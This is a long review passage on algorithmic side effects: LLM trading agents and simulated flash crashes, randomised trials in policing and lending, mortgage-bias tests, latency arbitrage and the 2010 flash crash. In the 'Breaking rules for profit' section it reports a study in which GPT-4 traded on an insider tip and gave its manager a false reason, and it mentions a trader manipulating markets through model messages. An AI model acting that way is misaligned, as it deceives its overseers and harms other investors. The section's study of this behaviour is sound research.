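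The main reason was their reluctance to make concessions. Most improvements to an offer were of a single cent, and GPT-5.4 traders usually waited until the buying and selling prices had almost met. If a buyer offers $1.50 and a seller asks $2.50, closing the gap takes about 100 one-cent steps, so a round of 300 turns has room for roughly three such deals. Gemini traders typically accepted a price when the gap was still about 50 cents. Holding out for a slightly better price deprives both sides of a worthwhile trade, since anyone who has not traded by the end of the round earns nothing.

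Struski and colleagues acknowledge that longer rounds might have produced more trades. They did not design the experiment to compare large models with small ones, so the smaller GPT model's success may have little to do with its size.

To look for collusion, Dou and colleagues measured how much more their Q-learning programs earned than traders would earn by competing. With language models, a price above the competitive level is weaker evidence of cooperation, because these models may miss that level without cooperating.

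### How many agents turn a fall into a crash

In the experiments so far, researchers either changed the asset's value or let the traders unsettle the price themselves. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined how language-model traders would affect a market after someone else's large sale had disturbed it.

In the first test, three models received a series of market snapshots. Each snapshot contained recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, and the model had to buy, sell or hold. The models reacted differently to falling prices. GPT-5.6 Luna neither bought nor sold. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89 per cent of cases after a 6 per cent fall if its holding was already losing money. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes sold in the same situation, but it often bought if it had only just acquired its shares.

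The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in a $100 share, with hundreds of agents that bought and sold at the rates they had measured. Ordinary investors in the simulation bought when the price fell below $100, which normally brought it back up. Without agents, the price fell by 2.6 per cent when an outside seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes. Wang and Saxena call a fall of at least 5 per cent a flash crash. The same sale caused one in 32 per cent of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94 per cent with 300. It took 800 Gemini agents to reach a similar frequency (92 per cent), and Luna agents had no effect.

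A faster sale of 220,000 shares caused a fall of 9.2 per cent by itself. The fall again grew with the number of DeepSeek agents, reaching 13.8 per cent with 200 agents, 17.3 per cent with 400 and 23.7 per cent with 800. With 400 agents, the people whose money the agents managed ended up 6.9 per cent worse off than if they had kept their shares.

Ross and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their first experiment, most likely because their traders had different information. Those traders had an estimate of the asset's value, so they saw a falling price as a bargain. Wang and Saxena's agents knew only the price and their own losses, and could take a fall as a reason to leave the market.

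The number of agents needed for a crash depends heavily on the market's depth, which the researchers chose. Three hundred agents together hold 90,000 shares worth $9 million, and Wang and Saxena compare their market to a thinly traded stock. They report that the US broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026. A few hundred agents is a small fraction of that, but to cause a crash they would all need to hold the same obscure share and use models that react in the same way.

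The crash rates are also uncertain because the agents' behaviour in each situation comes from nine answers. When the researchers redrew those answers at random, the share of runs that crashed ranged from 40 to 100 per cent for 300 DeepSeek agents and from 0 to 100 per cent for 800 Gemini agents.

### Which safeguards helped

Wang and Saxena also tested several ways to stop the agents from making matters worse. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

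| Safeguard | After the smaller sale | After the larger sale |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic ten-minute freeze on agents' orders after a sharp fall | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Limits on each agent's holding and losses | 3.3% | 9.2% |

Both safeguards work outside the language model, which matters because an agent in the simulation takes four minutes to reach a decision. When 400 DeepSeek agents made a decision every minute instead, the larger crash deepened to 35.9 per cent because they sold sooner as prices fell.

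The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 per cent. The more familiar stop-loss order instead sells the agent's shares at that point. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, this made the price fall by more than half, because the first sales pushed other agents past their own limits and their sales triggered still more. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks only reduced the larger crash from 17.3 to 12.9 per cent.

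An automatic freeze sometimes halts trading unnecessarily. In an hour without any shock, it stopped the DeepSeek agents about 0.6 times and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger caused fewer false alarms.

### Agents with real money

In all these experiments, the researchers set how strongly orders moved the price and how much money was available to correct mispricing. The other traders never learned to exploit the language models, and none could withdraw from the market in alarm. Researchers can use the simulations to identify a chain of events that leads to a crash, but not to estimate how often it would occur on a real exchange.

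Studying agents that trade real money avoids some of these problems. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two groups of cryptocurrency-trading agents that they ran themselves. In the first, agents traded users' own money in 3,505 accounts for 21 days in early 2026. The agents were poor at keeping gains. About 43 per cent of positions were at least 3 per cent ahead at some point within a day, yet nearly half of those ended in a loss. Leading models did not differ measurably in the quality of their decisions when compared on 416 recorded situations.

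Barton and colleagues calculate that a mechanical rule for closing positions would have improved results by 0.39 per cent per position. Such rules usually sell at a preset gain or loss. This finding conflicts with the stop-loss result, since a rule that helps each account could be dangerous if thousands of accounts use it in the same market. The agents' returns cannot resolve the conflict, because they measure how well the agents served their owners rather than how their trades affected everyone else.

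### Breaking rules for profit

Besides moving the price, a trader can harm others by breaking the rules that protect them. The best-known test of whether a language model will do this is *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023). They had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio for a company under pressure to improve its results. GPT-4 knew that management disapproved of insider trading, but when it received a tip about an unannounced merger, it bought the shares in most runs and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

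Nobody had told GPT-4 to trade on the tip or lie about it, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can occur without an instruction. It resembles a side effect of pursuing good results. But the researchers made the situation as tempting as possible, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the frequency of the behaviour in the experiment is weak evidence of how often current models would do it in ordinary use.

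*Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Byrd's *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025) showed that a reinforcement-learning trader can influence other traders through messages from a language model. A "pump and dump" normally means promoting an asset to raise its price and then selling it to the people who believed the promotion. If a program can discover that messages are profitable, limiting its trading orders alone will not be enough, because some of the harm may come from its messages.

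### Mortgage files that differ only in race

Researchers test language models as loan officers with a method long used to detect discrimination by people. They make two copies of a loan application that differ only in the applicant's race, and ask the model for a decision on each. Suppose a model approves 900 of 1,000 applications when the applicant is described as white, and 850 of the same applications when the applicant is described as Black. Income, debts and property are identical within each pair, so apart from random variation in the model's answers, only the stated race can explain the difference.

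In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues took real US mortgage applications, varied the race and credit score, and asked commercial language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gap was largest for applicants with low credit scores and for riskier loans. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

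In the earlier lending models, a lender pursuing profit refused good borrowers because it never saw whether they would have repaid. The language models in this test had no profit to maximise and no record of their own loans to learn from, so the disparity most likely comes from their training text. A lender could therefore introduce the same disparity by buying a general-purpose model, even if its own past lending had been fair.

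A real lender has little reason to show a model the applicant's race. US mortgage lenders record race largely so that the authorities can check for discrimination, and they can leave it out of the file the model reads. But a name, an address or a gap in credit history can still suggest race. A test that changes only the stated race cannot measure how a model responds to those clues, and an instruction that works when race is stated may not work when it is implied.

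Altered files also have no repayment history, so the test can show that a model treats two otherwise identical applicants differently, but not which decision was right. A model that refused every applicant would pass with no racial gap, while turning away everyone who would have repaid. The model only recommends a decision. Whether a biased recommendation leaves an applicant without a loan depends on the officer or software that receives it, and on whether another lender would treat the applicant more fairly.

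## Randomised trials in policing and lending

Randomised trials can measure what happens when police officers and lenders act on a system's output. Researchers designed most of these trials to test whether the system achieved its objective, such as less crime or more profit, so there is less evidence about side effects.

### Software against crime analysts in Los Angeles

In the best-known trial, three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) tested patrol software between November 2011 and January 2013. For each shift, an algorithm and a crime analyst separately mapped 20 squares, each 150 metres wide, with a high risk of burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles. The algorithm was the aftershock model that Lum and Isaac later ran on Oakland's drug records. A random draw then decided which map officers received for the next 24 hours (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015, *Randomized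 Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*). The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They visited the squares when they had time and chose what to do there.

The software forecast crime more accurately than the analyst. In the Southwest division, the researchers judged each map on the days when officers were following the other one. The software's squares contained 4.7 per cent of the crimes, compared with 2.1 per cent for the analyst's. In two divisions of Kent Police in England, where officers received neither map, the software's squares contained 1.4 and 1.7 times as many crimes as the analyst's.

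It is less clear that the software reduced crime. Mohler and colleagues report a 7.4 per cent reduction, but this figure comes from comparing software days on which officers spent more time in the squares with software days on which they spent less, not from comparing software days with analyst days. Each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that means 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division than the estimated 58 if officers had never visited the squares. On analyst days the estimated reduction was less than half as large and could easily have been due to chance. The paper's projected saving of $17.3 million a year for the LAPD is also relative to no patrols in the squares.

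The trial randomised which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the squares. Officers have less spare time on days with many crimes, so more patrol time could coincide with less crime even if the patrols prevented nothing. This problem should affect both maps similarly, so the difference between them is more reliable than either estimate alone. That difference is about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of roughly 0.7, so it could well be zero.

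The crime totals in the paper allow a simpler comparison.

| Division | Crimes per software day | Crimes per analyst day |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 8.38 | 8.43 |

Overall, about 1 per cent fewer crimes occurred on software days, but random variation alone would typically produce a gap of about 3 per cent. The true advantage may be larger if patrols on a software day also deterred crime on the following analyst day. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

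Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) concede in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the data are too imprecise to show that the software reduced crime more than the analysts did. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to programme evaluations, nevertheless describes the 7.4 per cent as a statistically significant advantage over the analysts.

Mohler and Brantingham, two of the 2015 paper's seven authors, had co-founded PredPol. They and three co-authors held shares in it, and the remaining two worked for the police forces in the trial. The paper discloses all of this and includes the figures needed to question its main result.

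### Whom the officers arrested

Brantingham and his co-authors went back to the trial to see whether the software had changed the racial make-up of arrests. The table adds up their figures for the three divisions. It includes only Black, Latino and white people, and scales up the software figures for North Hollywood, which had fewer software days than analyst days.

| Arrests | Number | Black | Latino | White |
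|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole divisions, analyst days | 5,470 | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| Whole divisions, software days | 5,325 | 41% | 46% | 13% |
| Inside the squares, analyst days | 169 | 49% | 40% | 12% |
| Inside the squares, software days | 326 | 56% | 34% | 10% |

They found no statistically significant difference in racial shares, either across the divisions or inside the squares. A difference across the divisions would have been hard to detect, because 94 per cent of arrests on software days took place outside the squares. Even if all 326 people arrested inside them had been Black, the Black share for the divisions would have been only about 43 per cent. The comparison inside the squares is more relevant, but it rests on too few arrests to show whether the rise from 49 to 56 per cent was real or due to chance.

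Arrests inside the squares almost doubled, while the total for the divisions stayed about the same, so arrests became more concentrated in the places that the software picked. The software's choices also changed slowly. In Southwest, 62 per cent of its squares were still on the map 30 days later, compared with 3 per cent of the analyst's. People who lived in the software's squares could therefore expect police attention for weeks, at an average of about half an hour a day for each square.

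Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the extra crime in the squares the software chose. In North Hollywood and Southwest, arrests per recorded crime were about the same with either map. In Foothill they were lower with the software, 8.5 per cent compared with 14.9. This explanation is reasonable, but recorded crime is an imperfect measure here because an officer who discovers an offence and makes an arrest adds to both counts. More intensive policing can therefore raise arrests without raising arrests per crime.

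A bigger limitation is that the Los Angeles analysts also chose their squares from police records, mainly maps of the previous week's crime. The software and the analysts may therefore both send too many patrols to neighbourhoods where victims report a larger share of crimes. If so, a trial would find no difference between the maps, because both would be wrong in the same way. Brantingham and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the arrests were already biased, only that the software did not detectably add to any bias.

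The trial was also a poor test for a feedback loop like the one in the urn model. Each morning the software updated using the past year's records, including crimes recorded while officers were following the analyst's map. The analyst also saw crimes recorded on software days, so any loop would have affected both maps. To detect one, a police force would have to use the two methods in separate areas for long enough for the records to diverge.

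Arrests make up only about 1.6 per cent of the 1.5 million contacts that Los Angeles police have with the public each year. Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops and searches. They think an increase in these is unlikely, because officers would have had to make fewer arrests per stop for total arrests to stay the same. That argument works for the divisions, where total arrests did not change, but not for the squares, where arrests rose.

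Brantingham and colleagues answer the critics as PredPol does, by saying that the public reported most of the crimes in the data. They add that any feedback loop would pull officers towards places where victims had asked for help. They describe the earlier studies as "hypothetical scenarios or thought experiments", but agree that these showed the need to check for biased arrests. They are more pessimistic about software that uses personal information, or that forecasts drug offences and other crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue. In the published version, they disclose that Brantingham and Mohler were directors of PredPol as well as its co-founders.

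According to The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020), the two founders say the study indicates that their methods do not lead to higher minority arrest rates. This is a fair summary for the divisions as a whole, but arrests of Black and Latino people inside the squares rose from 149 to 294.

### Shreveport's forecasts and the stops that followed

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested their own forecasting model, which they were not selling, in 2012. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood evaluated the trial for RAND in 2014. The trial randomly assigned three districts to use the model and three similar ones to keep using conventional maps of recent crime. Both groups could pay officers overtime to deal with property crime. The model estimated the probability of at least one property crime in each block over the next month, and its maps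 showed blocks above 40 per cent in orange and those above 60 per cent in red.

The evaluators found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts that used the model. With only six districts and few crimes in each, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The police also failed to hold the monthly meetings at which commanders were supposed to agree on tactics, and the hours officers spent on the programme fell by more than 60 per cent over the trial.

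Results varied with the commander. In the first four months, property crime in two districts was 35 per cent lower than in their comparison districts, a statistically significant difference. Both had the same commander, who used dedicated patrol cars and selected officers for the work. The third district, under another commander, had no significant change. The early success may be due to the tactics, the additional hours or the maps, and one commander's results are not enough to separate their effects.

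A forecast of property crime can also lead police to act against other conduct, such as a minor violation on a block where the model predicted burglaries. In the two districts with the early fall, officers looked for people who were breaking local ordinances or acting suspiciously, stopped them, checked their records and asked about property crime. They searched anyone with a serious record or an outstanding warrant and made an arrest where they could. In the third district, officers concentrated on drugs and truancy.

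The trial's main outcome was crime, which cannot show whether these stops were justified or how residents felt about them. RAND lists better community relations among the programme's successes, but it bases this on its review of how the programme ran, not on the randomised comparison of crime. The evaluators also estimate that the districts with the model spent 6 to 10 per cent less than the others. This difference is a saving only if both groups would otherwise have needed the same number of officer hours.

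The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, a summary from the agency that funded the work, recommends changes for later trials. Both groups should use the same tactics with equal effort, and researchers should check whether the two kinds of map send officers to different places. In Shreveport the predicted hot spots changed so little that the police needed to run the model only once a month.

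### Marked cars in Philadelphia

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) focused more on what officers should do with a forecast than on whether software improved it. The researchers randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. The first group worked as usual, without the software. In the second, officers heard at the start of their shift which squares were at risk. The third and fourth groups also had a car dedicated to those squares, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The software, HunchLab, picked three squares per district for each eight-hour shift. The trial covered property crime for three months in the summer of 2015 and violent crime for three months the following winter.

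Property crime in and around the squares was 31 per cent lower than expected when marked cars patrolled them. It was 40 per cent lower in the eight hours after the cars had left, which is evidence that offenders don't simply wait for the patrol to end. Neither unmarked cars nor briefings made a meaningful difference. Violent crime was higher than expected in some of the results, but there were so few violent crimes in the squares that these results are hard to interpret.

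Even the property-crime result rests on small numbers. The five districts without the software had 68 property crimes in and around the predicted squares during the trial shifts. A 31 per cent reduction from that level would prevent about 21 crimes in three months, or four per district. Ratcliffe and colleagues doubt that the benefit was large enough to change crime across a district, and CrimeSolutions rates the programme "No Effects".

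The trial cannot show that the software caused the fall, because the districts with marked cars had both a forecast and a dedicated patrol. A marked car following an analyst's map might have done just as well. The briefings were closer to a test of the software alone, and they did not reduce crime. However, the researchers had handicapped the software by making it choose three squares in every district, even where there was hardly any crime to predict.

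The software also added some randomness to its choice of squares because officers in another city had found it boring to keep returning to the same place. The randomness was not meant to correct for selective observation. HunchLab's possible inputs included household income, rents and vacant homes, so it could have directed patrols towards poorer areas for reasons other than past crime. The main outcomes were property and violent crime, so they do not show whether residents of those areas were stopped or arrested more often.

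The disagreement over policing continues. In July 2026, the R Street Institute described the results of software that predicts where crime will happen as mixed.

### Car loans approved by people or by an algorithm

A lender can run a cleaner comparison than a police force because it decides on each application separately and can later see whether the borrower repaid. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams studied an experiment that randomly assigned about 140,000 car loan applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. Profit per loan was 10.2 per cent higher with the algorithm. Its loans carried higher interest rates but defaulted less often, and its advantage was greater for riskier and more complicated loans.

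A lender can make the same extra profit by charging more interest or by preventing defaults, but only the second can help borrowers. Suppose it makes 100 one-year loans of $10,000. If it raises the interest rate by one percentage point, it earns up to $10,000 more, all of it from borrowers. If better decisions prevent two defaults that would each have cost it $5,000, it also gains $10,000, and two people may avoid losing a car and damaging their credit records. However, a lower default rate can also mean that the algorithm refused more people, including some who would have repaid, and profit per loan doesn't include them because it covers only loans that were made.

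The trial therefore gives good evidence that an algorithm can serve a lender's objective better than its staff do. To judge the side effects, a researcher would also need to follow the applicants, including those refused, to find out what they paid elsewhere and whether they kept their cars.

### Small loans by phone

Researchers have followed borrowers more closely in Africa, where many lenders offer small, short-term loans by phone at high interest rates. An algorithm usually approves or rejects each application within minutes, often using phone records because the applicant has no credit history.

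Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, evaluated one such loan in Nigeria. The lender approved some applicants at random, whatever their credit score. About three months later, they reported substantially higher well-being than applicants without automatic approval. The researchers found no significant effect on income, spending, resilience to financial shocks or women's economic power, and could rule out large changes in either direction. Randomly offering approved borrowers a larger loan made no significant difference.

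This is encouraging for people who worry that such loans do immediate harm. But three months is short for a debt problem to develop, and a minority of borrowers can do badly even when the average result is good. The trial also measured the value of getting a loan, not of letting an algorithm choose the borrowers, so a person approving the same loans might have produced the same benefit.

In *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2021) studied a similar question in Malawi without randomly assigning access to loans. They compared people whose credit scores were just above the lender's cut-off with people just below it. If the cut-off is 600, for example, someone with 601 is probably very similar to someone with 599, but only the first can get a loan. They found no clear sign that access to loans left people worse off, even though many borrowers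 paid late and incurred high fees. The result applies to people near the cut-off and may not hold for much riskier borrowers.

The randomised part of the Malawi study was a short course on borrowing, delivered by phone. The course improved people's knowledge of the loan terms but did not reduce their borrowing. Clearer information may still help people choose, but a regulator should not count on it to reduce expensive borrowing.

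### Changing phone habits to look creditworthy

Applicants who know that a lender looks at their phone records have a reason to change how they use their phones. Suppose people who make many calls in the evening tend to repay. A lender that rewards evening calls will soon receive applications from people who make them only to get a loan. These people waste time and money on the calls, and evening calls become a worse predictor of repayment.

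How much people change a habit depends on the reward and on how hard the habit is to change. If each additional call is worth w to an applicant, and making m additional calls takes money and effort worth cm²/2, the applicant gains most overall by making w/c additional calls. With w = 10 shillings and c = 2, that is five calls. For a habit that is much harder to change, with c = 20, it is half a call. A lender can therefore expect less gaming if it gives more weight to habits that are hard to fake, even when they predict repayment slightly less well.

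*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested this idea in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, and the researchers offered them cash rewards for particular habits to measure how readily they changed each one. The researchers then trained a decision rule that allowed for these changes. When participants knew how the rules worked, the new rule made more accurate decisions than a conventional one.

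The finding weakens the common argument that credit models should be kept secret because applicants would game a published one. But the participants were competing for small cash rewards, not for loans they had to repay. Real borrowers might try harder for a larger sum or hold back for fear of debt. A rule that is hard to game can still be unfair. Income and a stable address are difficult to fake, but relying on them could exclude people who are poor or move often but would repay.

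### Why there is no comparable trial of AI trading

No published trial appears to have introduced AI trading programs into randomly chosen parts of a market to measure their effect on everyone else. Giving a program to half of a broker's customers and comparing the two halves' profits would be fairly easy, but the comparison could miss a crash that the program caused, because both halves trade in the same market and could both lose money.

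For some questions, a trial can randomise by share. Between 2005 and 2007, the US Securities and Exchange Commission lifted certain limits on short selling for about a third of the shares in a large index and kept them for the rest. But selling can spread from one share to another. Suppose AI programs trade in half the shares and cause them to fall by 5 per cent. Investors who need to cover their losses then sell the other shares, which fall by 4 per cent. Comparing the two halves would give an effect of only 1 percentage point, even though the programs caused the whole market to fall.

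Switching the programs on and off from day to day, as the LAPD did with its maps, has the same carry-over problem, because traders keep shares overnight and may change their plans if they know the programs will be back on tomorrow. Such a trial could also easily miss rare events. If the programs cause one flash crash every two years of use, a year-long trial that runs them on alternate days has only about a one in five chance of including one. Few exchanges or regulators would agree to cause a crash on purpose.

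## What market records and inquiries show about automated trading

Exchanges keep records of orders and trades, so researchers can measure how trading programs affect other investors. The records show that the programs made trading cheaper on ordinary days, although races between the fastest firms offset part of the saving. The worst harm came in rare episodes lasting less than an hour.

### Cheaper trading in New York

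An investor who buys a share and immediately sells it loses the spread, which is the gap between the lowest price sellers will accept and the highest price buyers will pay. If those prices are $20.04 and $20.00, the spread is 4 cents. Shares with a lot of automated trading tend to have narrow spreads, but that doesn't prove trading programs narrowed them, because the programs may trade more in shares that already had narrow spreads.

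Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, got around this problem by using a change at the New York Stock Exchange. Until early 2003, the specialists who ran trading in each share published the best prices by hand. The exchange then introduced quotes that updated automatically whenever the order book changed. It switched shares over in stages, so the researchers could compare shares that had the new quotes with shares that did not yet have them.

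Message traffic rose after the switch, a sign of more automated trading, and spreads narrowed, especially for large companies. The effective spread, which is based on the prices investors actually paid, also narrowed. Adverse selection, the loss from trading with someone who knows more, fell too. A dealer who offers shares at $20.04 just as good news arrives will sell them too cheaply, and has to charge everyone a little more to make up for it. A program can update an old offer faster than a person can, so it doesn't have to charge as much extra.

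Hendershott and colleagues conclude that algorithmic trading caused the improvement. This follows only if the new quotes helped investors solely by making algorithms more active. But people could also see fresher prices, and some of the benefit may have come from that.

A narrow spread is also a poor guide to how easy it is to trade in large amounts or on days when markets are in trouble. It measures the cost of trading a few shares, but someone selling a million needs many buyers at prices close to the best one. According to *Cross-Asset Market Order Flow, Liquidity, and Price Discovery*, a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, automation and trading across several markets have made it harder to tell how liquid any one asset is, especially when prices are volatile. The paper cites 6 May 2010 and 24 August 2015 as days when trouble in one market spread to others.

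### Races to trade at old prices

Fast software lets a dealer withdraw an outdated offer, but it also lets rivals accept that offer first. Suppose a dealer in London is offering shares at £10.00 when a related price jumps, making the shares worth £10.01. The dealer sends a message to cancel the offer, while several other firms send orders to buy. If a buy order reaches the exchange first, the buyer gains a penny a share at the dealer's expense. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

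Ordinary market data show completed trades but not failed attempts to trade or cancel an order. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a research summary, likens this to seeing the winner of a race but not the losers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found the failed attempts in the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include orders that arrived after the shares had gone and cancellations that came too late. When several firms send messages about the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and some of the messages fail, there has probably been a race.

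Aquilina and colleagues examined 2.2 billion messages about the shares in the FTSE 350, an index of large UK-listed companies, over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. They found about one race a minute in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and about a fifth of all trading took place in races. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

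The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change). But dealers who expect to lose races set wider spreads, which all investors pay. The researchers put the cost at about 0.005 per cent of the value traded, or 50 pence on a £10,000 purchase and £50,000 for a pension fund that trades £1 billion. They estimate that eliminating these races would lower liquidity costs by 17 per cent. An exchange could end the races by collecting orders and matching them together at short, fixed intervals, so that arriving a microsecond earlier brought no advantage.

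The wider spread is a side effect, because a racing firm's profit does not include what other investors pay. It is compatible with the benefits in New York. If automation had narrowed a spread from 10 cents to 6, ending the races would narrow it by roughly one more cent. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. This figure is less certain than the London results because it assumes that other exchanges resemble London in 2015.

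### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US markets were unsettled before the flash crash began. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), Chilton (2010) attributed this to worsening economic news from Europe and said that sellers were struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon.

A mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index, so selling it brings a profit if the index falls. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) notes that the media identified the company as Waddell & Reed.

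The company used a program to carry out the sale. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the report on the crash by staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

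| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.32 | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders are among the first buyers and build up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2.41 to 2.44 | These fast traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holding. |
| 2.45 and 28 seconds | Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
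| 2.45 and 33 seconds | Trading resumes, prices stabilise and the E-mini soon starts to recover. |
| 3.08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price. |

The fall had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought cheap E-minis and sold the shares in the index or a fund that tracks it. Falling share prices then triggered retail investors' stop-loss orders, which added to the selling when very few buyers were left. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from their 2.40 prices. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but an investor who had sold at half the earlier price fell short of the 60 per cent threshold and had to bear the loss.

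### How resales told the program to sell more

The 9 per cent target was meant to limit the sale's effect on prices, according to a statement reported by Benefits Canada. The reasoning was that traders generally see high volume as a reasonable proxy for liquidity, because if many contracts are changing hands, there should be many people willing to buy.

On 6 May the proxy failed because much of the volume came from fast traders buying and quickly reselling. Between 2.41 and 2.44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of the total, but reduced their holdings by only about 2,000. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although other investors had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

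A simple calculation shows how strong this feedback loop can be. Suppose other traders would exchange B contracts a minute without the program, and each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading, including the original sale. If the volume settles, it settles at

V = B / (1 − 0.09m),

and the program sells 0.09V a minute. Take B as 10,000. If nobody resells, m is 1 and the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times, it sells about 1,640, and if each changes hands ten times, it sells 9,000. Above about 11 times, volume never settles, because every round of selling creates enough trading to call for a larger round. These resale figures are invented, but the limit of 11 follows from the 9 per cent target, since 1/0.09 is about 11.

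The extra fall in prices was a side effect of a badly chosen rule that ignored price. The company that used the program suffered too, because it sold many of its contracts at prices that its own selling had pushed down. A minimum price would have slowed the sale, but might have left the company unprotected if shares had kept falling.

### Disputes over the cause

The published figures suggest that the program's selling cannot fully explain the fall in prices. By 2.45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, so it sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next seven minutes, while prices were recovering. It was selling about twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall, but by then there were more willing buyers.

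It is also doubtful that the program kept to its 9 per cent target. If 140,000 contracts were a third of the total, about 420,000 changed hands between 2.41 and 2.44. Nine per cent of that is about 38,000, more than the program sold in the whole 13 minutes to 2.45. The program may have fallen behind when trading surged, in which case the feedback was weaker than the rule implies. Alternatively, the count of 140,000 may include both the buying and the selling side of each trade, which would roughly halve the estimate.

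Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues checked this in *The Flash Crash*, using confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the buying and selling accounts. They used the first three days to identify intermediaries, accounts that traded often but never held much for long. They called the most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers.

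The fast traders did not change their behaviour in the crash. The relationship between their holdings and prices was the same as on the previous three days, whereas it changed for the slower market makers. Together, the two groups never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, while the company wanted to sell 75,000. As usual, they held a small number of contracts briefly, which had never been enough to absorb such a large sale in a few minutes.

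The same records contain signs of the kind of speed advantage that Aquilina and colleagues later measured in London. In the three days before the crash, if fast traders bought more than they sold in a given second, the price rose in the next second and was still higher 20 seconds later. They also bought a disproportionate share of the last contracts available at the best price before it rose. Trading just ahead of slower investors was therefore part of the normal behaviour that fast traders kept to on 6 May.

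Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, propose another cause. Arbitrageurs normally keep the price of the E-mini in line with that of funds tracking the same index, so a seller in one market benefits from buyers in the other. The two economists found suggestive evidence that this link broke down. The company then had to rely on the remaining buyers in the E-mini market, which can be extremely expensive for a large seller.

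Kirilenko and colleagues summarise two further disagreements. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found that trading was unusually one-sided hours before the crash, which is a warning sign for dealers. The market data firm Nanex argued that the program never sent orders that would trade immediately, only orders that waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half its orders were immediate. This matters because an immediate sell order uses up the remaining buyers, while a waiting order does so only if somebody accepts its price.

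Chilton concluded that "there was no one culprit", which is reasonable because most of these explanations can be true together. A program that ignored price placed an unusually large sell order in a market short of buyers, and the usual link to buyers elsewhere failed. Nobody can test whether a different rule would have prevented the crash. The closest comparison is the company's earlier sale of the same size, which was not followed by a crash. However, the program's rule was not the only difference between the two sales, because the market was already under stress on 6 May.

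### Knight Capital's forgotten server

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in its trading software (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight agreed to the SEC's order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's software took orders from customers and divided them into smaller orders for the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

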